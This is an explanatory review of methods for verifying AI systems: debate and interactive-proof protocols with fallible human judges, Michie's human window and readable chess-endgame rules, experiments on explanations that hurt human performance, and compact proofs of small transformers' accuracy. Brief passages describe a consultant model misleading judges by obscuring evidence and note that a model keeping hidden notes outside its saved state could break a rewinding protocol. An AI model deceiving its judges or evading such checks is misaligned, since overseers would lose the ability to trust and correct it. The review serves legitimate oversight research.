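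The judge needs a number of human judgements roughly proportional to 1/ε and computing time that depends mainly on the length of the input and output. For most tasks, the judge's computer must also read a full description of the procedure, but only once for all inputs. The model's work is proportional to the size of the task. The protocol assumes that the task is robust and that rewinding erases everything the model could remember, but it doesn't assume that any model is truthful. A model that can store notes in a file outside the saved state could break the protocol, which seriously restricts its use with agents that use the internet.

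Guan and colleagues tested how much work this checking takes, using images of handwritten digits. A weak classifier, standing in for the human, labelled each image using only six pixels at a time and was right 59.4% of the time. The task was to find the majority vote of its labels over many different sets of six pixels. As the number of sets rose from 256 to 67 million, the median number of sets the judge had to check stayed between 74 and 80. With 67 million sets, the judge's computer took about an eighth of the time needed to compute the vote directly, while the model took about 59 times as long.

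The number of checks stayed level because the votes were so lopsided that about 30% of the answers could have been wrong without changing the winner. A task in which only 1% of the answers could be wrong without changing the result would need about 2,800 checks for the same confidence, by the formula that Guan and colleagues use. The test was also easy, because a judge could have settled the vote without any proof by polling about 150 sets at random. The protocol matters more when later questions depend on earlier answers, and this test included no such tasks.

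### A person who can make mistakes

These protocols treat the human's answers as the standard of what is correct, even if those answers vary. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, September 2026) instead allows for mistakes in the person's checks. It is also closer to ordinary use, because one person questions one model about an answer the model has already given.

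The person makes up to a fixed number of checks. One failed check leads to rejection. Each passed check adds evidence, by an amount that depends on two numbers: q, the highest chance that a false claim would pass the check if the person carried it out correctly, and c, the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

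The evidence starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 1/q̄. The person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ. Zhang and colleagues proved that this rule accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the model outputs and however it adapts to the questions. The person may ask for clarification, but doing so adds no evidence.

The main example is a model's answer that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that two sessions with the same speaker must not overlap, and checks some at random against the original records. Suppose there are 20 requirements, the organiser carries out 95% of checks correctly, and δ, the allowed chance of accepting a schedule with a conflict, is 5%. If the schedule breaks one requirement, a random check picks that requirement only once in 20 times on average, so the organiser needs 62 passes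 in a row before accepting. Checking all 20 requirements once would be quicker. And because each check is another chance to make a mistake, the method guarantees only a 4% chance of accepting a schedule that has no conflicts.

Checking only a small part works much better when a false claim fails many of the possible checks. To test whether someone has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly, a person can multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong answer passes this test at most half the time. If the person again carries out 95% of checks correctly, five passes are enough, and they will accept a correct answer at least 77% of the time. With 99% of checks carried out correctly, that minimum rises to 95%.

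Smaller questions help only if people make fewer mistakes on each one. Zhang and colleagues work out when this gain outweighs the drawback of having more checks, but users of the method must supply the values of q and c. Nobody knows how to establish either value for an open question, such as whether a plan is wise.

### Experiments with judges

In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits, varying how much of each image the judge saw. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise digits from a few pixels. Two agents, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, took turns revealing pixels.

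| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy without debate | Judge's accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% |

Two extra pixels raised the judge's accuracy by 11 percentage points without debate but by fewer than 4 with it, and the judge was much more accurate with four pixels from a debate than with six without one. So the choice of pixels mattered more than their number. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because the judge in a debate only had to choose between two digits instead of ten, although one of the agents was also trying to mislead it. Also, unlike pixels, statements in an argument can be ambiguous or false.

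Later experiments with people and language models as judges compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and takes questions. Zhang and colleagues report that judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In the experiments with people, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Asking the same consultant more questions would not necessarily have revealed that evidence.

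Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another about difficult science and general-knowledge problems. The answers that the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. No people took part, so the simulations do not measure how often a person would carry out a check correctly.

A 2020 experiment by William Saunders and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues also describe, came closer to measuring this. Each human judge saw only one step of an argument, as in the software example. The judges caught some of the invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

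## The view that human capacity sets the limit

In a debate, the judge can skip most of an explanation but still has to get the last step right, and people in Saunders's experiment often disagreed about single steps. The fifth view starts from the judge's limits. People can keep only a few things in mind at once and follow only a limited number of steps. On this view, an explanation that requires more than this gives them no reason to trust a system, even if the explanation is correct and much shorter than the network.

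Donald Michie developed this argument at the University of Edinburgh in the 1970s and 1980s. He worked mostly with chess, because its rules are exact and researchers can compare a program's knowledge with centuries of analysis by masters.

### Two ways to play perfect chess

Michie compared two programs that would both play perfect chess. The first, a minimax program, searches every line of play to the end, as Lomont's routine does for noughts and crosses. Michie put its length at about 10^4 bits, roughly a page of text, but it would never finish running. The second is a table that lists the best move for every position and needs only one look-up per move. Michie estimated its size at 10^45 to 10^50 bits, and the higher figure is close to the number of atoms in the Earth. *From Chinese Room to Human Window* (van Emden and Vellino) uses a later estimate of 10^50 legal positions, which also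 makes the table impossible to store.

Neither program would help a person. The minimax program is easy to check because it contains only the rules of chess and the principle that what is good for one player is bad for the other, but a person can't carry it out because human short-term memory fails after a few layers of moves and replies. Anyone could use the table if it were small enough to print like a telephone directory, but its entries don't explain why a move is good. Michie's human window includes only programs that a person can both understand and carry out, so it excludes both of these.

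Programs in the window use more memory and much less calculation than the minimax program. Some match a whole class of positions with a move. Others match a class of positions with an intermediate goal, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, and search only as far as that goal. Both kinds need a few easily recognised features that pick out each class. Some tasks may have no such features, and therefore no window. Michie thought researchers should check whether each task has a window and, if it does, build the program inside it.

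van Emden and Vellino add an economic argument. Memory and processing both cost money, and a program at either extreme uses a huge amount of one to save a little of the other. The cheapest program should therefore lie somewhere in the middle, where the useful concepts are. But a program can lie in the middle without being readable. AlphaGo's network, for example, is far smaller than a table of all Go positions and far faster than a full search.

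### The chess table and the steel mill

At a computing conference in Toronto in 1977, Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented a table for the endgame of king and queen against king and rook. It had about four million entries and gave the best play for both sides. The player with the queen can win from almost every starting position, and masters can ordinarily do so against any human. Two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, took the queen's side against the table. According to Michie, quoted by van Emden and Vellino, they tried many times and could not win.

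Berliner and Day then wanted to know the main ideas behind the defence. Thompson could not tell them, because the table contained only moves. Printed at 400 entries to a page, it would have filled 10,000 pages, and reading them all would have shown the two masters the defender's moves but not the reasons for them.

The episode casts doubt on the explanations that masters already had. Their account of how to win was short and worked against people, but it failed against the best defence. *Validation of Machine-Oriented Strategies in Chess Endgames* (Niblett, 1982) found that human play is almost never optimal even in simple endgames, and often gives away a win or a draw. Some explanations may fit in the human window only because they leave out what the best play requires. The episode does not rule out a short explanation of the perfect defence, since it involved no search for one.

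Michie's other main example was a mill for rolling hot steel slabs into thin sheet, where the Dutch company Hoogovens installed computer control in the 1970s. Each set of rollers in such a mill has to run faster than the one before, and a mistake can stop the whole line at great expense. The company kept human operators to override the computer if it seemed about to fail. The operators could not understand what the line was doing, and were tempted to intervene when the controller was working as intended. Once they had learned to hold back, they failed to intervene when they were needed. Output fell below that of mills with traditional controls.

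One mill is weak evidence, and output might have fallen partly for other reasons. An 18-month study followed to determine how much of the drop was due to the new controller. It recommended displays to help operators predict the mill's performance and understand the computer's decisions, a milder remedy than Michie's definition would suggest. Even with such displays, operators would be unable to do the controller's calculations themselves. To supervise a system, people probably need to understand it well enough to notice when something is wrong, but they may not need to be able to carry out its program.

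### Accurate trees that experts could not read

Writing programs inside the human window by hand was slow. Shapiro (1983) reports in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* that developers considered one working rule per day adequate progress. Experts can usually give the right answer more easily than they can explain how they reached it, so it seemed easier to have them supply examples and let a computer find the rules.

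ID3, a program by the computer scientist J. R. Quinlan, did this by building decision trees. A decision tree is a series of questions about a position, such as whether the black king can capture the pawn at once. Each answer determines the next question, until the tree classifies the position. ID3 builds a tree from a small sample of positions and tests it on all the others. If the tree gets any wrong, ID3 adds some of them to the sample and builds a new tree, repeating this until there are no errors.

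The resulting trees could be fast and perfectly accurate, but they were so complex that chess experts struggled to understand them, according to *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020). Shapiro describes even a table of just 48 rules, written by another researcher, D. Beal, as completely opaque. The table correctly determines whether king and pawn can beat a lone king, and a person could read it in a few minutes.

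### Splitting a problem into named parts

Shapiro wanted rules that were "brain-compatible", meaning that a person could understand them and check them mentally on any example. In the method, structured induction, an expert first divides the problem into subproblems and names each one. If a subproblem is still too complicated for a programmer to code directly, the expert divides it again. ID3 then uses the expert's examples to build a small tree for each of the lowest subproblems. Each finished tree becomes a single question in the tree above it.

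For king and pawn against king, with Black to move, the top tree has six questions. White wins if the answer to any of them is yes, and otherwise the game is a draw. The first question is whether the pawn can reach the far end of the board without help from its king. Four others cover particular kinds of position, and the last covers a rare case in which Black can stop either of two threats but not both. Five of the questions have small trees of their own, each with 7 to 20 nodes, where a node is either a question or a verdict.

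A second, harder problem was to decide whether White can win with a king and a pawn one step from promotion against a king and rook. Shapiro and two students, none of them strong players, spent four weeks dividing the problem into parts and supplying 101 examples. Their rules gave the wrong answer for 1,918 of the 209,718 legal positions, about 0.9%. The US master Danny Kopec then looked for positions where the rules failed. After six more weeks and a total of 364 examples, including some duplicates, 15 errors remained. Shapiro found these with a complete table of results and corrected them in under two hours.

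For comparison, Shapiro also had ID3 build single large trees from the same basic questions, without subproblems. These trees were equally accurate and averaged 96 nodes for the second problem.

| | King and pawn against king | King and pawn against king and rook |
|---|---|---|
| Legal positions | 83,622 | 209,718 |
| Examples needed for a single tree | 304 | 175 |
| Examples needed with named subproblems | 60 | 61 |

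The 61 examples were enough only in combination with the subproblems. Single trees that ID3 built from the same examples, without the subproblems, were right about 72% of the time, while always answering "White wins" would have been right 62% of the time. Shapiro estimated that the division into subproblems supplied 84% of the information needed to classify the positions. A person made that division, so most of the information behind the explanation came from human knowledge rather than from the learning program.

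Dividing the problem helps because human limits apply mainly to what someone has to keep in mind at once. The rules for the second endgame consist of nine trees on four levels, far too much to keep in mind together, but a reader can work through one tree at a time. The program could also print an account of each decision. In one position it made 12 basic tests before deciding that White could not win. A shortened account kept only the four tests that mattered, including that the black king guarded a key square and was not in its own rook's way. Kopec preferred the shortened account to the two longer ones, but he was the only person Shapiro asked.

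Readable rules did not need much more computing resources, which Shapiro measured as memory multiplied by running time. In the second endgame, the divided rules used about 18% more than the single trees, and in the first they used 23% less than the average single tree. However, a plain table for the first endgame used less than half as much as the divided rules. In that case, at least, the most efficient program was at one of Michie's extremes, not in the middle where the economic argument would predict it to be. van Emden and Vellino acknowledge that their argument applies to small endgames only in an idealised market for computers.

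### What short rules can hide

Shapiro concluded that people can handle a decision tree of up to about seven questions if the questions follow one another in a line. No controlled experiment tested this limit. Two of the trees for king and pawn against king exceed it, with eight and ten questions. Shapiro also relied on personal judgement to rate the readability of the different kinds of rules, from "poor" to "excellent".

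The number of questions in a tree also doesn't measure how complicated each question is. "Does any king control the intersect point?" is one short line in a tree, but it refers to a separate piece of code, and a person has to know what the intersect point is. In the first endgame, the researchers often changed the definition of a question to remove a single error. The trees stayed short, but the questions became so cumbersome that Shapiro thought these trees were harder to understand than those for the more difficult endgame. A short explanation can therefore be misleading if its complexity has moved into the definitions of its terms.

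Allowing a few errors can make rules simpler. One of the trees for king and pawn against king has two questions that deal only with special cases. Without them, the tree shrinks from 17 nodes to 13 and is still right in 99.998% of positions, with about two errors in 83,622. Shapiro suggests leaving such exceptions out of the rules and handling them another way. These exceptions are extremely rare, unlike the heavy tail that Lillicrap and Kording describe in Go.

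These successes were in very small domains. Niblett used a hierarchy of goals to write a provably correct strategy for king and pawn against king, but had much more trouble with king and rook against king and knight. Another researcher's two strategies for the knight's side both contained errors. Attempts to correct such strategies made them difficult to modify and "conceptually opaque". Shapiro's harder endgame also had four pieces, but the pawn was always on the same square and the rules only had to determine whether White could win, not choose moves. The endgame scholar A. J. Roycroft thought that in king, rook and pawn against king and rook, which has one more piece, even the greatest experts could neither explain correct play nor reliably produce it.

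But people can learn far more than seven rules. Shapiro cites an estimate that a chess grandmaster knows about 50,000 patterns, while the largest hand-written rule sets at the time had little more than 2,000 rules. Grandmasters take years to learn those patterns. How much explanation a person can use therefore depends heavily on whether they have minutes or years to study it.

### Explanations that made people worse

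Michie also proposed a standard for machine learning that he called ultra-strong. A program meets it if people perform a task better after studying what the program has learned. Ai and colleagues made this measurable by defining the effect of an explanation as the average accuracy of people who studied it minus that of people who learned from examples alone. If the result is negative, the explanation was harmful.

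They then proposed two bounds on useful explanations. The first concerns how complex a set of rules people can learn. If people can take in at most n rules, the bound is

B = mⁿ · p^((1+j)n)

Here m is the number of templates a rule can follow, p is the number of basic concepts, and j is the largest number of conditions in a rule. B is the number of different rule sets a learner might have to choose between. The theory predicts harm when an explanation comes from a collection of more than B rule sets. In the experiment m was 4, p was 2 and j was 2, so each additional rule multiplies B by 32, adding 5 bits of description length.

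The second bound concerns the effort of applying the rules. Ai and colleagues add up the size of everything a person has to keep track of while working through a position, counting a board of nine squares as nine items. They compare this total with the effort of solving the position using only basic concepts, such as what counts as a legal move and a win. If the rules don't save effort, the theory predicts no benefit.

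To test the theory, they needed a game that people had not already mastered, so they disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game. It has three islands with three territories each, and every territory is marked with one or more resources. A player wins by controlling a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The possible moves and wins correspond exactly to those of noughts and crosses, but most people would not notice.

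Participants first chose the best move in 15 positions. Five could be won in one move, five in two and five in three. They then trained on nine positions and took a second test on rotated and reflected versions of the first 15. During training everyone learned what a pair is (two marks in a line whose third space is empty) and saw which moves were right. One group also received explanations in words and pictures, based on rules that a program had learned.

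The rule for winning in two moves is to make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. The opponent can block only one pair, so you complete the other. To win in three, you first make a single pair, which your opponent must block, and then apply the two-move rule. The three-move strategy takes seven rules to write out in full.

The main sample was 58 people recruited online, 29 in each group. On two-move wins, the group with explanations did better in the second test than the group without them (p = 0.028, meaning that if the explanations had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time). On three-move wins, the groups started level, but the group with explanations then became less accurate (p = 0.005). The explanations made no clear difference to one-move wins, where the rule is just to make the winning move and so saves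 no effort.

Ai and colleagues think the three-move explanation did harm because people learned only part of it. One participant appeared to have learned to look for a pair, and did so even when an immediate win was available. This kind of harm has little to do with reading time, since anyone could read seven rules in a minute or two.

The evidence is thin, however. The researchers compared three kinds of position, and a common correction for three comparisons would require p below about 0.017. Only the loss passes that test. The analysis also covered only 58 of 90 people, because it left out anyone whose first score was far above or below average. A second sample of university students shrank to nine after the same selection, with only two in the group without explanations, and gave no significant result. Three earlier experiments with ordinary noughts and crosses, on undergraduates, schoolchildren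 and people recruited online, found no consistent effect. Ai and colleagues suggest that the adults already knew the game and that the explanations overwhelmed the children.

The bound on complexity was not an independent prediction either, because Ai and colleagues derived it from the same experiment it is meant to explain. They inferred from participants' written descriptions that the online group could handle about two rules and the students about four, which correspond to 10 and 20 bits. The three-move strategy needs 35 bits, which exceeds both limits. Testing the bound would require a new experiment with the limits fixed in advance.

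The written descriptions also suggest that people can use a strategy without being able to state it. Among online participants who had received explanations, only 2 of 37 descriptions of two-move wins were high quality, compared with 1 of 33 among those who had not. The researchers mostly asked about moves that participants had got wrong or hesitated over, so these numbers probably understate what people knew. Even so, Michie's two abilities, understanding a program and carrying it out, may improve separately.

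### Lines, terms and new concepts

Larger differences in length are easier to study if people can keep the explanation in front of them. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) asked people to check recommendations made to aliens, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew about food or medicine. In a typical explanation, an alien might be sad when it rains at the weekend, and a sad alien might want vegetables and either candy or spices. Participants saw the circumstances, the explanation and a list of recommended items, and decided whether the recommendation was good.

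The researchers wrote the explanations themselves so that they could change one thing at a time. Each explanation had 2, 6 or 10 lines, with up to 2 or up to 5 terms in each outcome. The researchers also introduced between one and five new concepts, such as a definition of "windy", and varied how many lines mentioned the same condition. Almost every increase in complexity made people slower, but extra lines and new concepts slowed them much more than repeated conditions did. People also seemed to prefer one complicated line to several simple ones that each defined a concept for the next.

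Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, extended this to three tasks. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or decided whether a change in circumstances would make a good recommendation bad or a bad one good. The study measured response time, accuracy and how easy people found each explanation to use. New concepts again affected performance more than repetition did, with similar results across all three tasks and for both food and medicine. Someone shortening an explanation will therefore probably help readers more by removing unfamiliar terms than by removing repeated ones.

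Differences in how familiar and reusable the concepts were may explain why these results seem to conflict with structured induction, which makes rules readable by adding named concepts. Kopec already knew most of the chess ideas in the rules he tested, and could use any new ones in thousands of positions. Participants in the alien experiments had to learn each definition from scratch and could not reuse it, because every question involved a different alien. The experiments therefore measured the effort of learning a new concept but little of the benefit of reusing it. Lage and colleagues also cite earlier work in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes helped people work out more quickly what a program would do.

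A shorter explanation is not always better, even for the same reader. Lage and colleagues describe one study in which people found it harder to predict a model's output from longer explanations, a task that uses each explanation once. They also describe a study in which more complete explanations helped people form an accurate idea of how a recommendation system worked, which is knowledge they can apply again.

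None of these experiments gave people long to learn. Experiments with nine training positions, or with a new alien for every question, can show what someone can absorb in an hour or less, but not what a trained inspector could absorb in a year. Training might considerably increase how much people can absorb, and researchers have already taught chess grandmasters some concepts from the program AlphaZero. Such training would have to produce concepts that apply to many of a system's decisions, because an inspector who needs a new definition for every case is no better off than the participants who met a new alien each time.

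## Does understanding a network shorten the proof of what it does?

The length of a proof doesn't depend on who reads it, unlike the length of an explanation a person can use, so proofs offer a cleaner way to test the first two views against each other. If an explanation has to be as long as everything a network has learned, knowing how the network works should do little to shorten a proof about it. If a short account of the main mechanism is enough, that account should make the proof much shorter.

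Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small networks on one task, worked out how the networks did it, and measured how far this knowledge shortened a proof of their accuracy.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks, each from a different random starting point, to output the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks are transformers, the type of network behind language models, with a single layer and 8,320 weights. The layer uses attention, which gives each position in the list a score, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and passes on an average of the information at those positions, weighted by the shares. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible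 lists.

The behaviour claim is that a network is right on at least a certain percentage of lists. A proof consists of a program that computes a percentage from the network's weights and a mathematical argument, written once, that this percentage never exceeds the true accuracy for any weights. Because the argument is short, Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program carries out. This measures the effort of checking a proof and excludes the time people spend studying the network and looking for the proof.

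The brute-force proof runs the network on every list, which gives the exact accuracy and takes about 140 trillion operations. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a checker using no information about a network's internals needs a number of runs proportional to the number of possible inputs in the worst case.

### How knowledge removes cases

Gross and colleagues found that the networks work in two steps. First, they give larger numbers more attention, with each number getting about 3.4 times the share of the number one smaller. In the list 10, 50, 53, 7, the 53 therefore gets about 41 times the share of the 50. The networks then copy whatever attention has picked out into their output. The order of the numbers and the direct path from the last number to the output have little effect.

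The first saving needs only a rough version of this account, in which the network gets its answer by attending to one position. Because attention takes an average, a mixture of two smaller numbers cannot cause an error if neither would do so alone. To cover the list 10, 50, 53, 7, the program can check lists that contain only 53, 7 and 10, and lists that contain only 53, 7 and 50. If the network gets all of these right, it must get the original right too. Every list therefore reduces to its largest number, its last number and one other, which leaves at most about 262,000 combinations. The program needs four million times fewer operations than brute force and still guarantees 95.3% accuracy on average.

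The next reduction uses two further details: numbers well below the largest get almost no attention, and the scores barely depend on the last number. The program can therefore treat each of the much smaller numbers as if it were the worst of them, and consider numbers two at a time instead of three. Further versions replace the full table of attention scores with an approximation in which each score depends only on the size of its number.

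| How the proof treats the network | Operations | Accuracy proved (average) | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs it on every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Considers three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Considers two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Also approximates the attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |
| Also avoids multiplying out the attention matrices | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

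The last three proofs take similar amounts of work because the networks are so small. The work these proofs save would be noticeable with a wider range of numbers.

The first saving is much larger for longer lists. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks, some of them on lists of up to 20 numbers. Brute force on 20 numbers would take about 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3. Considering three numbers at a time took less than two minutes and still guaranteed at least 88.4% accuracy.

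A crude understanding of the network removed nearly all of the computation, while the finer details removed comparatively little and weakened the guarantee a good deal. Such a proof also needs at least one operation per weight, because the program has to read each weight. Even the proofs with 2 million operations take about 250 per weight. In the AXRP interview with Filan, Gross described the target as a proof whose length depends on the number of weights plus the number of inputs, whereas brute force multiplies the two. For GPT-3 and its training text, a very good explanation would therefore reduce nearly 10^23 operations to less than 10^12, though the proof would still get longer as the network grew.

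### What the 102 proofs have in common

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, 100 of them variations on considering two numbers at a time, and applied them to the 151 networks. They drew two conclusions.

The first is that shorter proofs seem both to require and to provide more understanding. The measure of understanding is the number of unexplained values, meaning those someone would still have to measure to describe a network's behaviour completely, assuming that the account behind the proof is right. For the brute-force proof, these are the 64 output scores for each of 16.8 million lists. The shorter proofs left fewer values unexplained, as the table shows.

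Some of this correlation is built in, because both numbers depend on how many cases a proof has to go through. The copying step is better evidence. The researchers did not understand its inner workings, and they could not find a way to check it efficiently. The proofs also led to a small discovery. Replacing the direct path's values with their average hardly weakened the guarantee, which showed that this path barely depends on the last number. However, the researchers acknowledge that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight. They also did not show that a short proof without understanding is impossible, only that they had failed to find one.

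The second conclusion is that a more faithful account of the network gives a tighter guarantee for the same amount of work. The approximation to the attention scores keeps only their strongest pattern, the one that depends on size. In a typical network, this pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. The approximation fits better when this ratio is higher, and networks with higher ratios tended to get higher guarantees. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

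Knowing which quantities hardly vary can also help. Suppose a score is the sum of y and −y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The sum is always 0. A proof that finds the lowest value of each term separately gets 0 and −10, so it shows only that the sum is at least −10, because it has used two different values of y. Someone who knows that the second term depends on y and almost nothing else can combine the terms first and avoid most of this loss. Gross and colleagues used a trick of this kind when considering two numbers at a time, which raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

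### Small errors with no pattern

ARC objects that a proof has to cover the worst case for any unexplained effects, and this objection applies even to these tiny networks. Gross and colleagues deleted the part of the attention scores that depends on the order of the numbers, and average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. A proof still has to allow for that part, even though an experimenter would reasonably conclude that it does nothing.

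The difficulty grows quickly when matrices are multiplied. Each attention score comes from a chain of four matrices, with a sum over 32 values at each of the three joins. Suppose someone has accounted for the main pattern in every matrix, and each leftover entry is either 0.1 or −0.1 at random. The leftover part of one score is then a sum of 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 products, each of them 0.0001 or −0.0001. These mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.02. But a proof that uses only the size of the entries has to allow for every product having the same sign, which would give a total of about 3.3. If two attention scores differ by 1, errors of 3.3 could reverse their order, so the proof guarantees nothing about that list, even though the actual errors of about 0.02 are too small to reverse the order and the network handles the list easily.

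In this task, the program can multiply out the matrices and look at the result. Without this step, the guarantee drops from 67.5% to 31.6%, as the last two rows of the table show. Most networks, however, have nonlinear operations between their matrices, such as setting every negative value to zero. Gross told Filan that accounting for all the possible outcomes of these operations takes about as much work as running the network on every input.

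Gross and colleagues call these errors structureless, and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they don't build up. In the interview, Gross said that essentially all of the work in these proofs goes into bounding errors rather than into the main account of how the network gets its answer. Gross compared this to explaining how a person grows, which would require describing the growth and also showing that nothing in the body acts like any known poison.

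Heuristic explanations avoid the problem by not requiring proof. Gross also favours checking a random sample of the leftover values, which would give a guarantee that holds with high probability. A third option is to retrain the network until the leftover values are small enough to ignore. Retraining would not remove all of them, because a value that is noise in one task may be useful in another.

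### Clock arithmetic and rearrangements

The networks that pick the largest number have no multilayer perceptrons, the layers of neurons that ordinary transformers place between their attention layers. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks that have one. These networks add two numbers on a clock with 59 hours, so 50 + 20 gives 11. Earlier researchers had worked out what goes into the neurons and what comes out, but had confirmed this only by trying every input.

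Yip and colleagues found that the neurons together estimate the area under a wave-shaped curve, with each neuron contributing one rectangle. They used this to calculate an upper limit on the whole layer's error for every possible input, without running the network on any. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of neurons and possible outputs. In the network they studied most closely, the limit was 48% to 70% of the quantity being estimated, depending on the frequency of the wave, while the actual error was 3% to 5%.

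A guarantee of 100% or more would have been useless, so the account does explain something, but the guarantee is still at least ten times too pessimistic. Some rectangles overlap and others leave gaps, and the resulting overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. Yip and colleagues did not know how to work out the cancellation without much computation, and they did not fully understand why the network's choice of rectangles gives such a good estimate. In this case, the loose guarantee reflected a gap in their understanding. Of the 151 networks they trained, 100 matched the account well enough for the calculation.

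In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used proofs to compare rival explanations. They trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into the single rearrangement that has the same effect. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs. Earlier researchers had published two explanations of how networks do this, and Wu and colleagues proposed a third that combines features of both.

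To turn their explanation into a proof, they had a program build an idealised network that follows it exactly. The program works out the margin by which the right answer outscores the others in the idealised network. Because the explanation treats all pairs alike, one run gives the margin for every pair. The program then calculates the most the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever this difference is smaller than the margin, the real network must be right.

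The proof took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 for brute force, and the advantage should increase with the number of rearrangements. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks for which the proof failed departed from the explanation in one of two specific ways. Among the networks without these departures, the average guaranteed accuracy was 91.7%.

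Wu and colleagues also turned one of the earlier explanations into a proof, which guaranteed 0% for every network. That explanation had seemed to do better in a more common kind of test, in which researchers alter parts of a network and see how its behaviour changes. But when they ran the same test on a network that could not work in the way the explanation described, the results also seemed to support that explanation. A tight proof supports an explanation much more strongly than passing such a test does. A failed proof is weaker evidence against an explanation, since the explanation may have been badly translated into mathematics, and the earlier one did describe real features of the networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend using such proofs to score the accuracy and simplicity of explanations found by any method.

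### Attempts on language models

People wrote all of these proofs by hand, for networks whose task has an exact mathematical definition. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which Gross also worked on, describes a method that could in principle work for any model. It uses a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder except that one set of features describes the values in many layers at once. The main experiments used a small TinyStories model with 33 million parameters.

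The proof first calculates how well the model would predict text if the crosscoder were exactly right. It then limits how wrong the crosscoder could be, one layer at a time:

εₗ ≤ Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + (new error in layer l)

Here εₗ is the largest possible error after layer l, and Kₗ is the largest factor by which layer l could magnify a difference in its input. If every K were 10, an error in the first layer could be 10,000 times larger four layers later. With current crosscoders, the recipe gives a useful guarantee for a single multilayer perceptron but none for the whole model.

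Gross was also not sure that the recipe would take less computation than brute force. Gross estimated that the main computation would be one run of the model for every pair of features, or about 2.4 million runs for the 1,536 features in this study.

More encouragingly, researchers can train an explanation to be easier to prove. Much of the new error in a layer arises when several features affect the same neuron. Penalising this during training increased the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the model's values. Keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer then preserved 63% of what the full set of features achieved, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. However, the crosscoder still described the later layers poorly. Its fidelity fell from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in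 the last.

*BlockCert* (2025) limits errors in a similar way. It replaces each block of a transformer with a simpler stand-in and certifies how closely the two agree. If no block magnifies the errors it receives, the total error is at most the sum of the blocks' errors, so ten blocks with an error of 0.01 each give a total of at most 0.1. If each block could double the errors it receives, the limit would be about 10.

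Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, help to distinguish pessimistic proofs from bad explanations. They studied how far sparse autoencoders and similar stand-ins for parts of five small language models could depart from the models when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. They proved an upper limit on the mismatch and also searched for inputs that made it as large as possible. For GPT-2, both figures rose in the later layers, which shows that the explanations got worse there and that the higher limits were not due only to pessimistic proofs.

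Retraining one of GPT-2's autoencoders with provability in mind reduced the proved limit by about 90% and the number of active features by 81%, to about 14, so the explanation became both shorter and more faithful. But only two or three of the 20 strongest features were certain to stay among the strongest when synonyms replaced the original words. Ladner and Althoff had to treat each layer separately, because current tools cannot follow a set of sentences through a whole model. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, likewise prove statements about attention only for inputs close to one example.

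Much larger proofs exist, but they support a different claim. The method in *Sable* (2026) took 92.5 seconds to prove that a computer had done a 32-billion-parameter model's arithmetic exactly on 4,096 tokens. The proof would be just as valid if the model's answer were false.

### Evidence that would carry over

The most convincing evidence would be a proof that a complete language model, even a small one, does better than guessing. A model that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8, so proving that a trained model's loss is below 12 would not show that it beats guessing. The proof would also have to take less computation than running the model on the same texts.

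Researchers would then need to show that understanding made the difference. A better explanation should give a tighter guarantee for the same amount of work, and a wrong one should fail. The reduction in work should also hold for larger models, say at a billion parameters rather than 33 million. If the guarantees still ruled out almost nothing, even though other tests showed that the explanations captured nearly everything a model does, the obstacle would be structureless error rather than a lack of understanding.

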